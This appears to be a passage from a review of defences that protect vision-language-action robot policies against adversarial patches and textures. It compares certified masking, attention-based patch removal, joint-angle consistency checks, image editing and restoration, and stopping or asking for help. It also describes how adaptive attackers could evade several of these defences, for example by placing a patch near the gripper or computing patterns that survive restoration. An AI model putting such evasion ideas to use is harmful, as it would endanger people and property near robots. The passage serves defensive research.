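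The size limit is the main restriction. The plate in the earlier comparison of random and adversarial patterns was 50 pixels wide, too large for P = 38. An object also appears larger in the wrist camera's image as the gripper approaches, so it may exceed the limit just before the grasp. The proof also requires a single choice of mask to cover the pattern in both cameras. An object usually appears in different places in the two images, and choosing among 64 mask positions separately in each would give 4,096 combinations. The main text does not explain how CertVLA handles this.

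The certificate applies to actions and does not guarantee that the task succeeds. To guarantee success, Lu and colleagues must also assume that a robot completes the task whenever all its actions stay within the tolerance of what the policy would do with two masks and no attack.

A run can also succeed without a certificate. If no first mask passes, CertVLA executes the actions from the mask with the smallest disagreement it found and continues, but the episode loses its certificate. If each check independently had a 99% chance of passing, an episode with 50 checks would be certified only 61% of the time.

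### Results with patches, textures and a real arm

The table gives mean success rates in percent over the four LIBERO suites. "Certified" counts only successful runs in which every check passed.

| Policy | Patches, defended | Patches, certified | Textures, defended | Textures, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
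| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

The textures come from the Tex3D attack. Lu and colleagues do not give success rates for the same attacks without the defence. In the original Tex3D experiments, π0 and π0.5 succeeded in about 30% of attempts, so the defence may have helped them a lot. However, the textures also had to stay within CertVLA's size limit, which could have weakened the attack. Some individual results were also worse than the averages. With textures, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 40% of runs on the Long suite, and π0 succeeded in 88% on Spatial but earned a certificate in only 38%.

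The certified rates are surprisingly high for α = 0.5, at which about half of new clean episodes should pass. OpenVLA-OFT passed in 94% of runs under attack. The calibration episodes were probably harder or longer than the test runs. The guarantee against attacks holds for any τ, but a higher τ allows larger deviations from the unattacked actions.

Lu and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real Piper arm, with ten attempts per condition. The policy succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with a patch, and six times with both a patch and CertVLA. Three of those six successes were certified. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference between four and six.

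The paper does not report the delay. With 64 masks, the policy has to run at least 66 times per decision: once without a mask, once with the first mask and 64 times with a second mask. At OpenVLA's six runs per second, this would take 11 seconds if the runs happened one after another, but a graphics card can process several masked images at once.

### When the adversarial object is the target

If the adversarial object is a bowl that the robot must grasp, a mask that covers the pattern also covers the bowl, and the policy has to act without seeing it. A certificate then means that the robot acts much as it would if the bowl were invisible.

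The check fails if hiding the bowl changes the policy's actions, so a policy that passes was probably not relying on the bowl's appearance at that moment. This can happen in LIBERO, where objects start so close to their training positions that a policy may reach for them from memory. Some of π0.5's 88.5% certified success may come from reaching from memory. A test with the same textures on objects in new places would show how much.

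Mask size matters for the same reason. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the masks without changing their number, defended and certified success both fell, and they fell more for OpenVLA-OFT than for π0.

### RECLAIM and the policy's attention

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for the patch instead of covering every possible position. A patch often draws the policy's attention, so the method searches for regions with high attention over many images. The gripper also attracts attention, so RECLAIM computes the arm's position in the image from the joint angles and reduces the attention score there.

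It then tries nine edits on up to five suspicious regions, such as blurring a region, painting it grey or filling it in from its surroundings. It scores each edit by

r + 0.3 × ΔH/(s + |ΔH|),

where r is the share of the region's attention that the edit removes, ΔH is the fall in the entropy (uncertainty) of the action tokens, and s is a scale set on normal images. An edit qualifies only if a different kind of edit to the same region leaves a similar pattern of attention elsewhere. The policy receives the image with the best edit. RECLAIM repeats the full search every 20 control steps and otherwise keeps the chosen edit as long as it passes some quick checks.

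Zhu and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA with 240 runs per attack over 40 tasks. Under the strongest patch attack of Wang, Han and colleagues, success rose from 0% to 52.9%, compared with 68.8% on clean images without the defence. Under three other patch attacks, defended success was between 38.3% and 54.6%. On NORA, another VLA model, it rose only from 37.1% to 40.1%, which chance could explain. (No whole number of successes in 240 runs gives 40.1%, but 69 in 172 does, so the two figures may not cover the same runs.)

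RECLAIM hardly changed clean success on average, leaving it at 67.5%, but lowered it from 50% to 30% on the Long suite. Those two Long rates come from only 20 runs each, but RECLAIM had a similar effect in tests with harmless patches, which used 60 runs each. With a grey square in the image, it lowered success on Long from 53% to 28%.

The average decision took 0.55 seconds, about twice as long as without the defence, though each full search took 5.9 seconds. The simulator pauses during a search, but on a real table an object could keep rolling.

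RECLAIM has not been tested against an attacker who knows the method, since Zhu and colleagues used patches computed without regard to the defence. Such an attacker could penalise attention on the patch when optimising it, or place the patch close to the arm, where RECLAIM discounts attention. A patterned bowl in the gripper would already be in that area. The tested patches stayed in one place in the image and covered only background, so removing them hid nothing the robot needed.

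### Comparing the image with the joint angles

Visual patterns cannot change a robot's joint-sensor readings, so a defence can check the camera image against them. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) use the joint angles to compute where the gripper should appear in the image. They compare this with the places where the policy's image features look like those of a robot. If the two are far apart, the defence raises an alarm and hides the image regions that contribute most to the mismatch. They found that two attack patches increase this distance in different ways. The strongest patch of Wang, Han and colleagues produces robot-like features where the patch is, as if a second robot were in view, while VLA-Hijack's patch weakens the features of the real arm.

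Against the same patch attack used to test RECLAIM, the defence raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 0% to 64%, while its success rate without the patch stayed at 68%. On a real WidowX arm, OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch, 5 of 20 with the patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

The team also tested two attackers who adapted to the defence. One tried to leave the robot's features unchanged, and the other tried to keep the alarm score low. Their patches either disrupted the policy and raised the alarm, or escaped detection but did little more harm than random noise. The tests covered only one basic attack, on OpenVLA and the Spatial suite. Wang, Xu and Li also acknowledge that an attack could change how the policy sees an object without affecting how it sees the arm, and a patterned plate could do this.

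In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) identified a feature inside the network that becomes active when a patch is in view, and suppressed it whenever a small detector detected a patch. When a patch appeared ten times per run, the defence raised π0.5's success rate only from 26.0% to 32.4%. Suppressing the feature all the time lowered the success rate in runs without a patch from 54.4% to 35.2%, so the method depends on an accurate detector.

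### Editing and restoring images

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) describes BYOVLA, a method that removes distractions from the image before it reaches the policy. A vision-language model first lists the objects that do not matter for the task. The method then blurs each one and measures how much the policy's actions change. If the commanded movement shifts by more than about 2 mm, an image editor paints the object out.

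On a real arm, ordinary distracting objects lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 100% to 60%, and BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 percentage points. With a smaller policy, Octo, BYOVLA restored the original success rate of 67%. Removing every irrelevant object did not restore it, perhaps because Octo's training images contained clutter and the edited images looked unusual. BYOVLA's checks took about two seconds with Octo, plus up to three seconds for the vision-language model, and the team ran them only once per attempt.

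BYOVLA could in principle remove Yang and colleagues' patterned sphere from the image, because the sphere has no role in the task. But it would leave a patterned plate whenever the instruction mentions the plate. Hancock and colleagues did not test computed patterns, which might also mislead the vision-language model.

The Corruption Restoration Transformer is a separate network that repairs images before they reach the policy. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, trained it on pairs of clean and damaged images. They call part of this process adversarial training, meaning that a second network is trained to distinguish restored images from real ones, not that the policy is attacked.

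When black lines covered half of the image, restoration raised π0.5's success from 2% to 87%. On clean images, its success fell from 90% to 89%, and restoration added a delay of 10 to 50 milliseconds. But under random noise, restoration lowered π0.5's success from 87% to 79%, and it lowered SmolVLA's success on clean images from 43% to 33%. The restoration network had also trained on the same kinds of damage used in the tests. An attacker with access to the network could compute a pattern that survives the repair, because gradients pass through it.

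### The defences side by side

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether camera images, joint angles and recent actions are consistent, then repairs the image, shortens the movement or stops the arm. The researchers tested it on checkerboard patterns that appeared in the images after a clean start. The repair relies on an earlier clean image, so it may not help if an adversarial object is on the table from the beginning.

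All success rates are percentages, without the defence and then with it.

| Defence and policy | Attack or disturbance | Retraining | Clean success | Success under attack | Added delay | Adaptive attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertVLA, π0.5 | Object textures within a size limit | None, but needs calibration | Not reported | Not reported → 94.5 | Not reported | No, but the proof covers one |
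| RECLAIM, OpenVLA | Patches on the background | None | 68.8 → 67.5 | 0 → 52.9 | 0.3 s on average, 5.6 s per full search | No |
| Joint-angle check, OpenVLA | Patches | None | 68 → 68 | 0 → 64 | Not reported | Yes, two |
| Detect and Suppress, π0.5 | Patches that come and go | Detector only | 54.4 → 54.6 | 26.0 → 32.4 | Not reported | No |
| BYOVLA, OpenVLA | Ordinary distractors | None | 100 → not reported | 60 → 80 to 85 | About 2 to 5 s at the start | No |
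| Restoration network, π0.5 | Black lines over half the image | Separate network | 90 → 89 | 2 → 87 | 0.01 to 0.05 s | No |
| ActFovea, π0 | Checkerboard overlays | None | 93.0 → 93.8 | 49.3 → 90.3 | Not reported | No |

The largest gains in the last three rows came against disturbances that were not computed to mislead the policy, so they are not evidence of protection against adversarial objects. Only the CertVLA experiments used patterned objects, and none of the defences was tested against a texture optimised for many tasks at once.

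### Stopping and asking for help

A defence that cannot repair the image could still stop the arm, but it has to act quickly. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) let a patch act on OpenVLA-OFT, then removed it and let the robot continue. When they removed the patch two seconds after it had begun to affect the actions, the robot completed only 36.2% of the LIBERO-Long episodes. It completed 89.9% when they replaced the patch with random action errors of the same size, and 87.0% when the errors kept pointing in one direction. The patch therefore led the robot into positions that were unusually hard to recover from. In every failed run, the robot ran out of time, and no object had left the workspace. Returning the arm to its starting position might have saved some of these runs, but the team did not test this.

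Stopping the robot whenever a check fails can end runs that would have succeeded. If π0 had stopped at every failed CertVLA check, a quarter of its successful runs with textures would have ended early, lowering its success rate from 84% to 62.5%. With OpenVLA, the joint-angle check raised a false alarm on 1.7% of clean images. If these alarms were independent, 82% of clean runs with 100 images would contain at least one. Stopping only after several alarms in a row would prevent most of these interruptions, but the patch could affect the robot for longer before it stopped.

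Yu and colleagues found that π0 still succeeded in 76.2% of runs when the camera images lagged three frames behind. A simple rule that paused the arm whenever images were old reduced this to zero, while ActFovea raised it to 86.0%. When the camera kept sending the same old image, ActFovea stopped the arm in all 2,000 runs, and the robot completed no tasks. Without ActFovea, the robot completed 3% of tasks and otherwise kept moving without usable images. Stopping the arm this way holds the gripper's last command, so the robot does not drop what it is carrying, but the arm may still collide with something.

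A robot could also ask a person for help. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the uncertainty of a VLA model's action tokens to decide when to ask. This method may fail under attack, because a targeted pattern is computed to make the wrong token more probable and can leave the policy confident in it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a robot asks too often because its uncertainty is poorly calibrated. In the earlier example of 20 robots doing a total of 2,000 tasks a day, a false request in 5% of tasks would mean 100 interruptions. At three minutes each, they would take five hours of someone's working day.

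Human help is most useful when the cause of failure stays in the scene. A person who removed a patterned plate after the robot's first request would prevent most later failures, while retries might not. The request should include the image region that triggered the alarm, so that the person knows which object to remove. An attacker who only wants to interrupt the work could still do so by triggering the alarm.
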